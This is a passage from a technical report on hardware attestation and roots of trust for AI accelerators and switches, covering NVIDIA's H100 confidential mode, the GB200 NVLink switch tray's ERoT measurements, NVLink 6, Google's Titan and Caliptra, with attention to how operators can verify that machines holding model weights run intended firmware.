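| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
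|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Lets the verifier check the device identity certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Ends the chain at NVIDIA |

The substitution in the last row protects against a compromised driver that creates its own root key and issues a complete set of false certificates under it. Every signature in that set would be valid, but the chain would not end at the root certificate that the verifier already holds.

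The verifier then checks NVIDIA's online status service to see whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. This lets NVIDIA withdraw a GPU whose key has leaked, and also lets it make any GPU fail attestation for every customer who checks online. Nertney says isolated sites can verify reports locally but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

### The 64 records and NVIDIA's reference values

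Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with a measurement type, a size and a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the VBIOS and driver versions. The measurements sit in dedicated hardware registers that firmware can extend but not simply overwrite.

A GPU has too many registers and too much memory to measure completely, so NVIDIA measures the firmware and the registers that matter most for security. It also records some security events and user policies, which the customer's software has to interpret because they have no single correct value.

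NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Anyone can download them from an NVIDIA service, and a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, explains how. A typical manifest identifier is "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", in which GH100 is the H100's chip and the final number is the driver release. The VBIOS has its own manifests because NVIDIA releases it separately. A verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching manifests, checks their signatures and compares the report's measurements with the allowed values.

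An outdated release still matches its own manifest, so the customer's policy needs a minimum version to reject it, unless NVIDIA has revoked the old manifest's signing certificate.

Customers can run NVIDIA's verifier inside their own virtual machine or send the GPU's signed report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. If they use the service, their software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits, the GPU includes it in the report, and the service checks it. The service stores the nonce for 24 hours and rejects any repeat for the same GPU, but only if the repeat reaches the server instance that handled the first request.

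Running the verifier locally only partly removes the dependence on NVIDIA. According to Intel, whose own attestation service also accepts reports from NVIDIA GPUs, the local verifier still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. As with its networking products, NVIDIA both vouches for the GPUs and supplies the values that customers check them against.

After a successful check, the customer's software can set the GPU to a "ready" state. Until then, the GPU does not accept programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs.

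### What the "driver" measurements leave out

Despite the name "driver manifest", the report does not cover the NVIDIA driver running on the host or in the virtual machine. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described compiling and loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The GPU's measurements still matched the manifest.

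According to the reply, the GPU measures its fuses, its firmware in flash and the firmware files that the driver loads onto it. The "driver" values refer to the files that the driver loads, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

The GPU's report verifies the GPU's firmware but not the driver at the other end of the encrypted connection, and this gap could expose model weights. In confidential mode, the driver holds the keys that encrypt data on its way to the GPU. An intruder could add a few lines to the driver that copy those keys to a network address, without changing the GPU's report. The customer has to detect this change another way, such as through measurements of the virtual machine from the CPU's confidential computing system. A disk-integrity feature such as Linux's dm-verity, which checks files against a known hash, can extend that protection to the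 driver.

### The 2026 study of the H100's confidential mode

The most detailed independent evidence comes from a study by Gu and colleagues, presented at the machine learning systems conference MLSys in 2026. They investigated how confidential mode works and whether data stays protected as it passes between the CPU and the GPU. Because they could not see inside the GPU, they added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and substituted modified libraries to observe the closed-source parts indirectly. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and papers.

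The test server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. It did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so the team assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host from reading it. They tested two of these VMs, one running Red Hat Linux with driver 550.54.15 and the other running Ubuntu with driver 570.86.15. The findings therefore cover single H100s, not the multi-GPU modes or Blackwell.

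#### The register scan

A host normally controls a GPU through a 16-megabyte window of registers that it reaches over PCIe. In confidential mode, the host is a potential attacker, so the GPU activates a firewall that hides most of the window. Gu and colleagues simulated the attacker with a program that read the entire window four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

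| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is strong evidence that the firewall works on a real server. The scan cannot show whether the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA does not publish what most of them do. Some have to stay open so the operator can manage the card. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain each exposed register and why the host needs it. The program only read the registers, and a register that returns zero could in principle still accept a write.

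#### Data between the CPU and the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the two exchange data through staging buffers in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. When the driver starts, it opens an SPDM session with the GSP and establishes a master secret. From this secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines that move bulk data.

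The researchers identified six paths through these buffers. They found none that let a host simply read the customer's data, but most exposed information about the traffic.

| Path | What an attacker on the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Could read queue information, and reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Could distinguish large transfers from small ones by their timing |
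| Reports of GPU memory errors | Could see when a new error arrives, which the researchers consider a low risk |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory management | Could alter SEC2's queue pointers, although SEC2 still checks the signature on each command |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Could read the wipe commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

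The first path carries the driver's commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the headers and queue pointers readable. An attacker can easily find them in the virtual machine's tens of gigabytes of memory, because a table lists the address of every page in the queue and its first entry is the table's own address. The attacker can check each 4,096-byte page until one begins with its own address. An attacker can use the headers to follow the driver's activity and, in some cases, infer the type of command with high accuracy. Changing the read and write pointers could make the GSP skip a command or process one twice.

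For the second path, the team timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time because the fixed cost of each request dominated, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The timing therefore reveals something about a transfer's size but nothing about its contents.

The sixth path matters most to an owner of model weights because CUDA software loads the weights onto the GPU. Gu and colleagues could see that this software obtained encryption keys from the driver, but not how it used them. They infer that it must encrypt the weights before placing them in the staging buffers, but acknowledge that this is reasoned speculation. The study found no leak of weights, but it did not independently confirm that none exists.

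The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommends encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and either making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. These flaws do not break the FSP's boot chain. A GPU with a perfect attestation report would still have the same readable headers, because they come from the design of the genuine software.

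Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the protection that NVIDIA promises. To protect the unencrypted weights in the GPU's own memory, NVIDIA relies on the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip package. The white paper says that confidential mode disables the GPU's debug port and limits the BMC to basic information about the card's health. An intruder who took over the BMC should therefore learn little about a customer's work, but could still switch the machine off.

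### Conflicting accounts of which processor signs reports

Public sources agree that the FSP starts first among the GPU's own processors, but they disagree on what happens next and on which processor signs the attestation report.

| Source | Signs the report | Starts the other processors |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA engineer in the 2024 forum thread | GSP, in a separate attestation partition | FSP starts the GSP, which starts SEC2 |
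| NVIDIA patents, as Gu and colleagues read them | SEC2, which alone can reach the identity key | Not covered |
| NVIDIA conference talk from 2023, as Gu and colleagues report it | FSP | Not covered |
| Linux kernel documentation | Not covered | FSP starts the GSP's firmware without SEC2, on Hopper and Blackwell |
| NVIDIA's driver code, as Gu and colleagues read it | Not covered | On Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP |

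Gu and colleagues' account is not entirely consistent. They first follow the patents, writing that only SEC2 can access the identity key. Later they associate the identity certificate with permanent boot code in the GSP, which fits better with the forum reply.

The forum reply is probably the best guide to signing on the H100 because it answers a direct question about that chip, while patents often describe several possible designs, including some that never ship. The reply also fits the observed traffic, since the driver's SPDM session ends at the GSP. Changes between generations may explain part of the conflict over boot order. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA has been moving security functions from one processor to another, and the kernel documentation includes a warning that its details may change.

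They also argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security because the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary. That is true for a customer who only wants to know whether to accept a valid report, but less so when someone finds a bug. The GSP runs a large resource manager that processes commands from the driver. If the GSP also holds the signing key, a flaw in its firmware might let an attacker forge reports, unless the partition around the signing code keeps the attacker out. The same flaw would be less dangerous if only SEC2 holds the key. Without knowing which processor holds the key, a customer cannot tell from a security bulletin about one of them whether old reports are still trustworthy.

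### NVIDIA and Caliptra

Independent review would be easier if NVIDIA's GPUs used Caliptra, whose hardware design and firmware are public. NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 with Microsoft, AMD and Google, according to Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) in *Caliptra 2.1*. NVIDIA has a seat on the committee that decides major technical questions, and the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) list GPUs among the intended uses. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) also announced NVIDIA employees as speakers for Caliptra-related sessions at an industry summit in October 2026.

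No public document names any NVIDIA GPU as containing Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without naming an NVIDIA product.

The FSP and Caliptra both have a stage called first mutable code and derive keys from firmware measurements, but both ideas are common in modern roots of trust, so these similarities don't show that the FSP is based on Caliptra. The available documents for Hopper and Blackwell describe the FSP as NVIDIA's own processor. A buyer who wants an independent review of its permanent boot code would have to ask NVIDIA for access or for an auditor's report.

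## The GB200 NVLink switch tray: what is measured and who holds the keys

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs into one rack-sized machine. The NVSwitches that connect them sit in separate trays from the GPUs. Each switch tray is a small computer with two NVSwitches, an FPGA, a BMC and an x86 processor that runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based switch operating system. When developers split a model across many GPUs, intermediate results and sometimes weights pass through these switches. The tray's ERoTs are also NVIDIA's best documented, because the company publishes a full list of what each one measures.

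### Five ERoTs and a TPM

Six security chips in the tray sign reports, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. Five are ERoTs, and the sixth is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip that stores measurements and signs them on request.

| Chip that signs | What its report covers |
|---|---|
| BMC's ERoT | The BMC's firmware image |
| FPGA's ERoT | The file that configures the FPGA's logic |
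| Processor's ERoT | The UEFI firmware that starts the x86 processor |
| Two NVSwitch ERoTs | The firmware of one NVSwitch each |
| TPM | The programs that load NVOS, and some UEFI settings |

All six use SHA-384 hashes and sign with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. An ERoT reads the flash chip directly, while the TPM depends on the processor's software to send it each value. The TPM then combines the values in numbered registers by the usual measured-boot rule.

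NVIDIA's *TPM*, a manual page for InfiniBand switches that also run NVOS, describes three of these registers. Register 0 covers the UEFI firmware. Register 4 covers the boot loaders. The UEFI firmware measures a small program called Shim, Shim measures the GRUB boot loader, and GRUB measures the Linux kernel. Register 7 covers the Secure Boot policy, including the certificates the firmware uses to check those programs.

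NVIDIA publishes reference values only for registers 0 and 7 (NVIDIA, *TPM Measurements*, 2025). The TPM records which kernel started, but the customer therefore has nothing from NVIDIA to compare that record with. If an intruder replaced the kernel with an older, vulnerable one that NVIDIA had signed under the same certificate, registers 0 and 7 would stay the same. An operator can create a reference value by recording register 4 on a freshly installed tray, but has to repeat this after every NVOS update.

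The six reports also leave out the tray's CPLDs, small chips that hold basic board logic. The x86 processor updates them directly rather than through an ERoT, according to NVIDIA's manual for the tray's BMC.

### The 64 measurements

Each ERoT returns 64 numbered measurements. NVIDIA has reserved or retired 24 of them and publishes reference values for 28 of the remaining 40. The groups below apply to ERoT firmware version 01.04.0009.0000 and later.

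| Group | Entries with reference values | Entries without |
|---|---|---|
| ERoT's own firmware: the running copy, both stored copies and their headers | 4–6, 27, 28 | None |
| Component's stored images and their metadata, in both slots | 9, 10, 31, 32 | None |
| Image the component booted | 62, 63 | 35 (which copy booted) |
| Anti-rollback and key-revocation fuses, security version numbers, revocation mode | 14–20 | None |
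| Hashes of signing keys, for the ERoT and for the component | 46–49 | None |
| ERoT's permanent settings and configuration pins | 13, 45 | None |
| Debug tokens | 51 (status) | 50 (details) |
| Report format, component type and identifiers | 1, 2, 64 | 26 (serial number), 44 (position in the tray) |
| Version names, build dates and boot status | None | 36–43 |
| Reserved or retired | None | 3, 7, 8, 11, 12, 21–25, 29, 30, 33, 34, 52–61 |

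The "component" is whichever chip the ERoT protects. Its stored images and its booted image have separate entries because they can differ. NVIDIA describes entries 9 and 10 as "cached" hashes, which suggests that the ERoT calculates them and reuses them later. If an intruder changed the flash after the calculation, these two entries might be out of date. Entry 62 at least identifies the image the component started from.

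The fuse entries let a verifier check which firmware the tray would accept in future, as well as what it runs now. For example, a release might fix a serious flaw, and NVIDIA's reference values might assume that the operator has also raised the minimum security version. If a tray had the new firmware but the old minimum, its firmware images would match the reference values but its fuse entries would not. The operator would then know that an intruder could still reinstall the flawed version.

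A verifier can safely skip most of the entries that have no reference values. Version names and build dates add little when the hash already identifies the exact image, and serial numbers differ from tray to tray by design. Boot status could be more useful, but a verifier that follows NVIDIA's instructions ignores it.

NVIDIA supplies the reference values in signed manifests, as it does for its GPUs. The switch tray's manifests use a format called CoRIM. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the tray has three update packages and three matching manifests. The BMC's package always includes an FPGA image, so updating only the BMC or only the FPGA may leave the tray matching no manifest. The two NVSwitches share one set of values because they should run the same firmware. Entry 64 identifies which set applies to a given ERoT.

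The numbering in the table above can change with new ERoT firmware. NVIDIA tells verifiers to take the structure from each release's manifest instead of assuming a fixed layout.

### A check just after an update

A verifier can report false failures until both flash slots hold the same image. The following example shows which entries cause them during an NVSwitch update from version 1 to version 2. It assumes the ERoT refreshes its cached hashes as soon as the flash changes.

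| Moment | Active slot (entry 9) | Inactive slot (entry 10) | Booted image (entry 62) | Comparison with version 2's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 | All three differ |
| New image written, no restart yet | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 | 9 and 62 differ |
| Restarted, background copy running | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Only 10 differs |
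| Copy finished | Version 2 | Version 2 | Version 2 | All three match |

In the two middle stages, the tray matches neither version's manifest, so a strict verifier would reject it. The inactive slot's metadata (entry 32) would normally differ too, as would its security version number (entry 19) if the release changed it. The second NVSwitch may be at a different stage, so one switch can pass while the other fails.

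Ignoring the inactive slot is risky because an intruder might put an old, vulnerable image there and wait for a chance to boot it. It is safer to compare entry 10 with version 1's manifest as well. If it matches, the copy is probably unfinished, and the verifier can check again after several minutes. If it matches neither version, or still matches version 1 much later, someone should investigate.

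The BMC also reports whether the background copy has finished, but the ERoT doesn't sign that status, so an intruder who controls the BMC could keep reporting an unfinished copy to explain away a bad image. The BMC's manual describes a setting for automatic background copies, which is off in NVIDIA's sample output. NVIDIA says only that the setting determines whether updates block other work, so operators should find out how it affects the second slot before they write a rule for the verifier.

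### From verifier to BMC to ERoT

An outside verifier cannot contact the ERoTs directly. It collects their reports through the BMC in these steps.

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC's Redfish service, which has its own network port, and requests the list of ERoTs.
2. It downloads the certificate chain of the ERoT it wants to check. NVIDIA's chain is in certificate slot 0.
3. It sends the BMC a request with a fresh nonce, the slot number and a code that asks for all measurements.
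4. The BMC passes the request to the ERoT as an SPDM message over MCTP, a protocol for traffic between management chips. The ERoT signs the measurements together with the nonce.
5. The verifier asks the BMC for the status of the task until it is complete. In NVIDIA's sample run, this took about a second.
6. The verifier downloads the signed report, checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the manifest.

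An intruder who controls the BMC could refuse or delay the request, or claim that the ERoT is broken. The intruder could not forge a report, because the signing key is inside the ERoT. A missing report should therefore count as a failed check. If an operator treats it as a routine network fault, an intruder can avoid detection by withholding bad reports.

The nonce protects against old reports only if the verifier chooses it. Suppose an intruder takes over the BMC on Tuesday. Before altering the FPGA's firmware, they ask its ERoT for a report and save it. On Wednesday, the verifier asks for a report and lets the BMC choose the nonce. The intruder returns Tuesday's report and nonce, and the signature is valid. If the verifier had sent its own random number, the saved report would have contained the wrong nonce.

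This mistake is easy to make on the GB200 tray. Operators can also request ERoT reports through NVOS, whose command accepts an optional 256-bit nonce. If the operator omits the nonce, as the example in NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* does, the BMC generates it. Using NVOS doesn't bypass a compromised BMC either, because the BMC still collects the measurements.

The TPM's signed reports, called quotes, are available only through NVOS, not the BMC. The requester must supply a nonce of up to 512 bits, but the sample command in NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* uses "12". If a verifier used nonces of two hexadecimal digits, an intruder could collect a good quote in advance for each of the 256 possible values. The same sample requests registers 1 and 2, for which NVIDIA publishes no reference values.

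A correct nonce doesn't prove that the report came from the right tray, because an intruder could forward the request to a healthy tray, whose ERoT would sign the fresh nonce with a key backed by a genuine NVIDIA certificate. To detect this, the verifier needs its own record of which ERoT belongs in which tray. The serial number in entry 26 can help, even though NVIDIA's reference values leave it out.

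### Signing reports and signing firmware

NVIDIA says that only the ERoT or TPM has its private attestation key and can use it. If nobody kept a copy of the key, neither the operator nor NVIDIA can sign a false report once the device has left the factory. But according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), the company supports only its own certificates for ERoTs, all of which lead back to an NVIDIA root, so NVIDIA decides which devices count as genuine.

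The TPM has a similar chain, which NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) traces from NVIDIA's root through a TPM authority and a factory authority to the key that signs quotes. The TPM also has an endorsement key, which its manufacturer certifies. That key can only decrypt, so it cannot sign quotes, but it gives the customer some evidence about the chip from a company other than NVIDIA.

The separation between device identity and firmware signing matters most when someone steals a key, because each key allows a different kind of attack.

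| Power | Who holds the private key | What a thief could do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sign one ERoT's reports | That ERoT | Forge reports from that device |
| Certify ERoTs | NVIDIA | Make an impostor device look genuine |
| Sign component firmware | NVIDIA | Make the ERoT accept altered firmware, whose hash would match no manifest |
| Sign reference manifests | NVIDIA | Publish false reference values, but not install altered firmware |

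NVIDIA signs manifests under a separate certificate chain with its own root, according to NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*. A thief would need both the firmware key and the manifest key to make altered component firmware pass a careful check. NVIDIA holds both keys, so the separation would not stop NVIDIA itself from doing this.

Altered firmware for the ERoT itself is harder to detect because it helps produce the report and could include false measurements. NVIDIA says the ERoT's certificates follow the DICE standard, so an earlier stage of the chip's boot should record a hash of the altered firmware in a certificate. A verifier should check that hash as well as the measurements.

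#### Revoking keys and adding an owner's key

The BMC's manual describes the firmware keys in unusual detail. Its sample response for the BMC's ERoT shows 64 key positions. The ERoT accepts positions 25 to 31, uses 25, and lists the other 57 as revoked. NVIDIA doesn't explain why so many are revoked, and some may never have held a key for this product. The response also includes commands to revoke keys and to raise the minimum security version. The sample shows that minimum as 1, so an operator can at least read it, whereas NVIDIA's guide for the DGX H100 does not give it.

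These commands only take permissions away. Another sample response, for an NVSwitch's ERoT, suggests that the owner may also be able to add a key. It lists actions including "CAKInstall", "CAKLock" and "DOTDisable", without explaining them. The names match a design for device ownership transfer (DOT) written by two NVIDIA employees, Chris Hillier and James Zhang, and published by the Open Compute Project.

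Under this design, the owner installs a public key called the code authentication key (CAK). The device then accepts only firmware that the owner has signed, and it can also still require the vendor's signature. The owner can leave the key in temporary memory, where it disappears when the power goes off, or lock it with a second key. An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can install only the second key, which prevents an intruder from claiming the device.

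The design has two weaknesses. The device trusts the first person to install a key, so an intruder who installs one before the owner does could take control of it. The vendor can also remove the owner's keys during repairs. A vendor may let owners turn this override off, but it doesn't have to. An owner who turned it off and then lost the second key could have a device that nobody can unlock.

If the feature works on the GB200 tray as the Open Compute Project describes, an AI developer could make its switches reject even a new NVIDIA-signed release until the developer had signed it too. The commands for this are listed in a sample response, but that doesn't show that NVIDIA enables them for customers. NVIDIA documents no such option for HGX. The Open Compute Project also recommends that devices include the owner's keys and the ownership status in their reports. None of the ERoT's 64 measurements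 is labeled as either, although the key hashes in entries 46 to 49 might reflect an owner's key.

### Debug tokens

A debug token is a signed file that lets a particular device run debug firmware. Engineers need this firmware to diagnose and repair production machines, but it may also switch off protections. On the GB200 tray, staff use the BMC to collect a token request from each of the five ERoTs. They download the requests, combine them with debug firmware on another computer, have the bundle signed, and install it with the ordinary firmware update command.

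Public documents don't clearly identify who signs the bundle. In the BMC's manual, NVIDIA refers only to "3s servers", which are most likely an internal NVIDIA signing service. A related tool for NVIDIA's network devices, *mlxtokengenerator*, fills in a token file but leaves signing as a separate step. Customers can therefore prepare a request, but NVIDIA describes no way for them to approve it.

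The tool's options suggest what the tokens unlock. The customer support type takes no firmware file, so it probably opens diagnostic functions in the existing firmware. The debug type takes a debug firmware file. Both types have versions that answer a challenge from the device. The BMC's manual labels the tray's tokens "CRDT", the challenge version of the debug type.

Entry 50 of the ERoT's measurements contains a nonce, the device's serial number and the ERoT's firmware version. If the ERoT checks all three, a stolen token would work on only one device and for only one request. NVIDIA does not list what the debug firmware can do. Owners of model weights most need to know whether debug firmware on an NVSwitch can read the data that passes through it, and only NVIDIA can answer that.

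Entry 51 records whether anyone has ever installed a token, whether one is installed now, and the total number of installations. This entry has a reference value, so a tray with an active token should fail the check. If the reference value is all zeros, a tray that engineers once repaired with a token would still fail after they removed the token. The operator would need to keep a repair record and allow an exception, or replace the part.

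### The NVLink 6 switch

On the GB200 tray, a separate chip reports on each NVSwitch. NVLink 6 belongs to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* listed the NVLink 6 switch chip among the devices that support SPDM attestation themselves. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists that switch chip separately from the external root of trust (ERoT).

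The switch very probably has an on-die root of trust. The second measurement in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* is a firmware hash for the Platform Security Controller (PSC), which NVIDIA defines as a security engine embedded in some of its devices. In BlueField network cards, the same controller is the IRoT, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*.

| | GB200 NVSwitch's ERoT | NVLink 6 switch chip |
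|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 64, of which 28 have reference values | 51, of which 17 have reference values |
| Hash of the main firmware | SHA-384 | SHA-512 |
| Inactive firmware slot | Measured | No entry |
| Signing keys and revocation fuses | Several entries | No separate entries |
| Configuration | ERoT's settings and pins | Hardware settings, plus separate hashes for NVIDIA's and the equipment maker's firmware settings |
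| Debug tokens | Current status and number of past installations | Use since the last reset and current use |

The NVLink 6 report has no entry for an inactive slot, so it should avoid the false alarms that follow an update on the GB200. But a verifier also could not use it to detect an old image in a spare slot, if the chip has such a slot. A single hash of the hardware configuration may cover the fuses, but a verifier could not tell from it which fuse had changed.

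The debug record distinguishes three kinds of token: one for customer support, one for debug firmware and one that NVIDIA calls "FRC" without explaining it. The reference value requires every bit to be clear, so the check fails if any token has been in use since the last reset. But a reset apparently clears the history, so someone could use a token, remove it and restart the switch, and the next report would contain no trace of it. The GB200's running count is better evidence of past access.

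Two more measurements should match hashes in the chip's certificates. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* explains the arrangement for a network card of the same generation. At each boot, the card creates two new certificates. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. The NVLink 6 list refers to certificates at the same two levels, so the switch probably works the same way. A verifier can then compare the firmware hashes in the report with those in the certificates.

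NVIDIA doesn't state publicly whether an ERoT still checks the switch's flash before the on-die controller starts. If it does, the switch would have two independent checks, as the H100 does. If not, only the on-die controller would check the switch's firmware. NVIDIA keeps the Vera Rubin switch and firmware manuals on its partner portal, where customers may be able to find the answer.

They may also need the portal for reference values. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists the devices whose manifests are on NVIDIA's public service, and the list includes neither the NVLink 6 switch nor the ERoTs. NVIDIA ships a signed manifest with the firmware bundle for the GB200's compute trays, and it may do the same for the new switch.

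NVIDIA remains the authority for the identity of the new Vera Rubin switch tray. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* includes certificates for the tray that chain to an NVIDIA root. Customers can add their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's on the ConnectX-9, but NVIDIA has not announced that option for the NVLink 6 switch.

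## Google's accelerator machines: Titan on the board and Caliptra in the chip

Google designs its own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and an external root of trust, a small microcontroller called Titan. Google also signs the firmware, runs the data centres and decides which machines may join its network. This gives it much more control over its machines than an NVIDIA customer has over an HGX board. Google's cloud customers have less to check, because its public descriptions of Titan are far more general than NVIDIA's list of measurements for the GB200 switch tray.

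### Titan between a processor and its flash

Titan sits on the SPI bus between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's boot firmware, much like the ERoT on an HGX board. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, the processor might be a server's CPU, a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator, but Google doesn't name a particular accelerator.

1. Titan holds the processor in reset and runs its own permanent boot code.
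2. Titan tests its own memory for signs of tampering.
3. The boot code checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes that firmware's identity into Titan's keys.
4. The boot code loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's boot firmware. The processor cannot reach its flash until this check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the processor from reset.
7. The processor's firmware starts any further stages. It can measure each one and send the result to Titan.

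The measurements in step 7 are less reliable than the check in step 5, because Titan no longer reads the code itself. If an intruder exploited a bug in the processor's boot firmware, that firmware could send Titan false values for everything that started later.

Titan also checks signatures during updates, so an altered image should never reach the flash. The check protects against sabotage as well as spying, since an attacker might push broken firmware to thousands of boards just to stop them from starting.

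### Who holds Titan's keys

Each Titan chip generates its own secret at the factory and burns it into its fuses. The programming station receives the matching public key but not the secret, then signs the public key and sends it to a Google registry. When a machine joins the production network, Google looks up its Titan's public key in this registry, where a counterfeit chip would have no entry. By contrast, NVIDIA's account of the H100 implies that copies of each private key exist outside the chip for a time.

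Google signs Titan's firmware with a key it keeps offline in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. Several people must approve the key's use, so one dishonest employee cannot sign a malicious release, although Google as a company still could. Google also signs the firmware that Titan checks for other processors.

### Credentials that only the intended software can unlock

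The job scheduler described earlier requests a machine's measurements before giving it work. Google also makes a machine's network identity unusable if the machine boots the wrong software. Every production machine has a credential, consisting of a key pair and a certificate, that it needs to communicate with other machines. Google seals this credential by encrypting it and attaching a condition for decryption.

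1. Google's automation software starts an update and tells the credential service which versions the machine should run.
2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan for a sealing key that works only if the machine boots those versions.
3. The service compares the key's condition with the intended versions. If they match, it issues a new credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine stores the result on disk.
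5. At later boots, Titan decrypts the credential only if the measurements meet the condition.

A machine that can use its credential must therefore have booted the intended software. Google calls this implicit attestation, because other machines can rely on the credential without reading any measurements.

Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in kernel version A. Google releases version B, issues new credentials sealed to B and revokes the old ones. A machine that stays on version A cannot decrypt its new credential, and other machines no longer accept its old one. It gets no jobs or user data until it runs version B, whether an intruder blocked the update or the update failed.

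Titan's own firmware can have vulnerabilities, so the chip's hardware ties keys to firmware versions. Each version can obtain the keys for itself and earlier versions, but not later ones. If version 4 has a serious flaw, Google seals new credentials with the version 5 key, so an intruder who reinstalls version 4 cannot decrypt them.

A chain of hashes is one way to produce this property, although Google doesn't specify the function it uses:

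K4 = H(K5), K3 = H(K4), and so on

The hardware would give firmware version 5 the key K5, from which it could calculate every older key. Version 4 would start with K4 and would have to reverse the hash to find K5. Newer firmware can therefore still read old secrets after an update.

Google applies similar conditions to stored data. According to its description of Titanium, the name for this whole hardware security architecture, Google's key service can require a report showing that a storage server's firmware is sound before it releases decryption keys to that server. With this requirement in place, a server with altered firmware could not read model weights stored on its drives.

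Like attestation, sealing reflects only the machine's state at boot, so an intruder who exploits the kernel afterward could still act under the machine's identity.

### Caliptra's design and governance

Google founded Caliptra, an open on-die root of trust, with AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The project began in the Open Compute Project, which publishes the major revisions of the specification. The Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance hosts the source code and documentation. The project keeps the design small and wants chip makers to use its hardware description and firmware unmodified. An independent review of Caliptra would then apply to every chip that uses it, although reviewers would still have to examine how each chip connects to it.

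#### What it measures

In the original arrangement, now called passive mode, Caliptra checks the signature only on its own firmware, not on the rest of the chip's firmware. Each boot stage measures the next and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores the measurements and signs reports on them.

Caliptra can store up to eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the chip sends more, Caliptra must turn attestation off until the next full restart so that it doesn't sign a report with missing entries. The measurements cover settings as well as code. The most important setting is debug access, because it can let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data straight from the chip's registers.

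A passive-mode report can be trusted only as far as the code that supplies the measurements. The draft specification for version 2.1 lists the threat of a chip sending manipulated measurements but leaves the countermeasure blank. Permanent boot code makes the first measurement hard to falsify, but a bug in a later stage could let an intruder falsify the ones that follow.

#### How it derives identity

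Caliptra follows the DICE pattern, with one key for each layer and one extra layer for the chip's owner.

| Key | What it depends on | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | The chip's secret | The vendor's certificate authority |
| Local device identity | The same secret and random values that the owner can add | Initial device identity |
| First-firmware key | Hash of the first changeable code, debug state and the owner's public key | Local device identity |
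| Runtime key | Hash of the firmware that runs afterward | First-firmware key |

The chip stores its secret encrypted in fuses, and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to decrypt it. In version 2's new mode, manufacturers can let Caliptra generate the secret, inject one from outside, or combine the two. Each certificate carries an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA-87 signature, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

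The owner's random values protect against someone who copied the chip's secret at the factory or in transit. The chip has two 16-byte slots for these values, and the owner can write to each slot only once. After the next reset, the chip has a new local identity that that person cannot calculate.

The owner then has to register that identity carefully. The initial identity alone isn't enough proof, because a thief with the original secret could certify a false local identity. The CHIPS Alliance also acknowledges that the method doesn't help if someone reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair. Someone who buys a used chip may find both slots already full.

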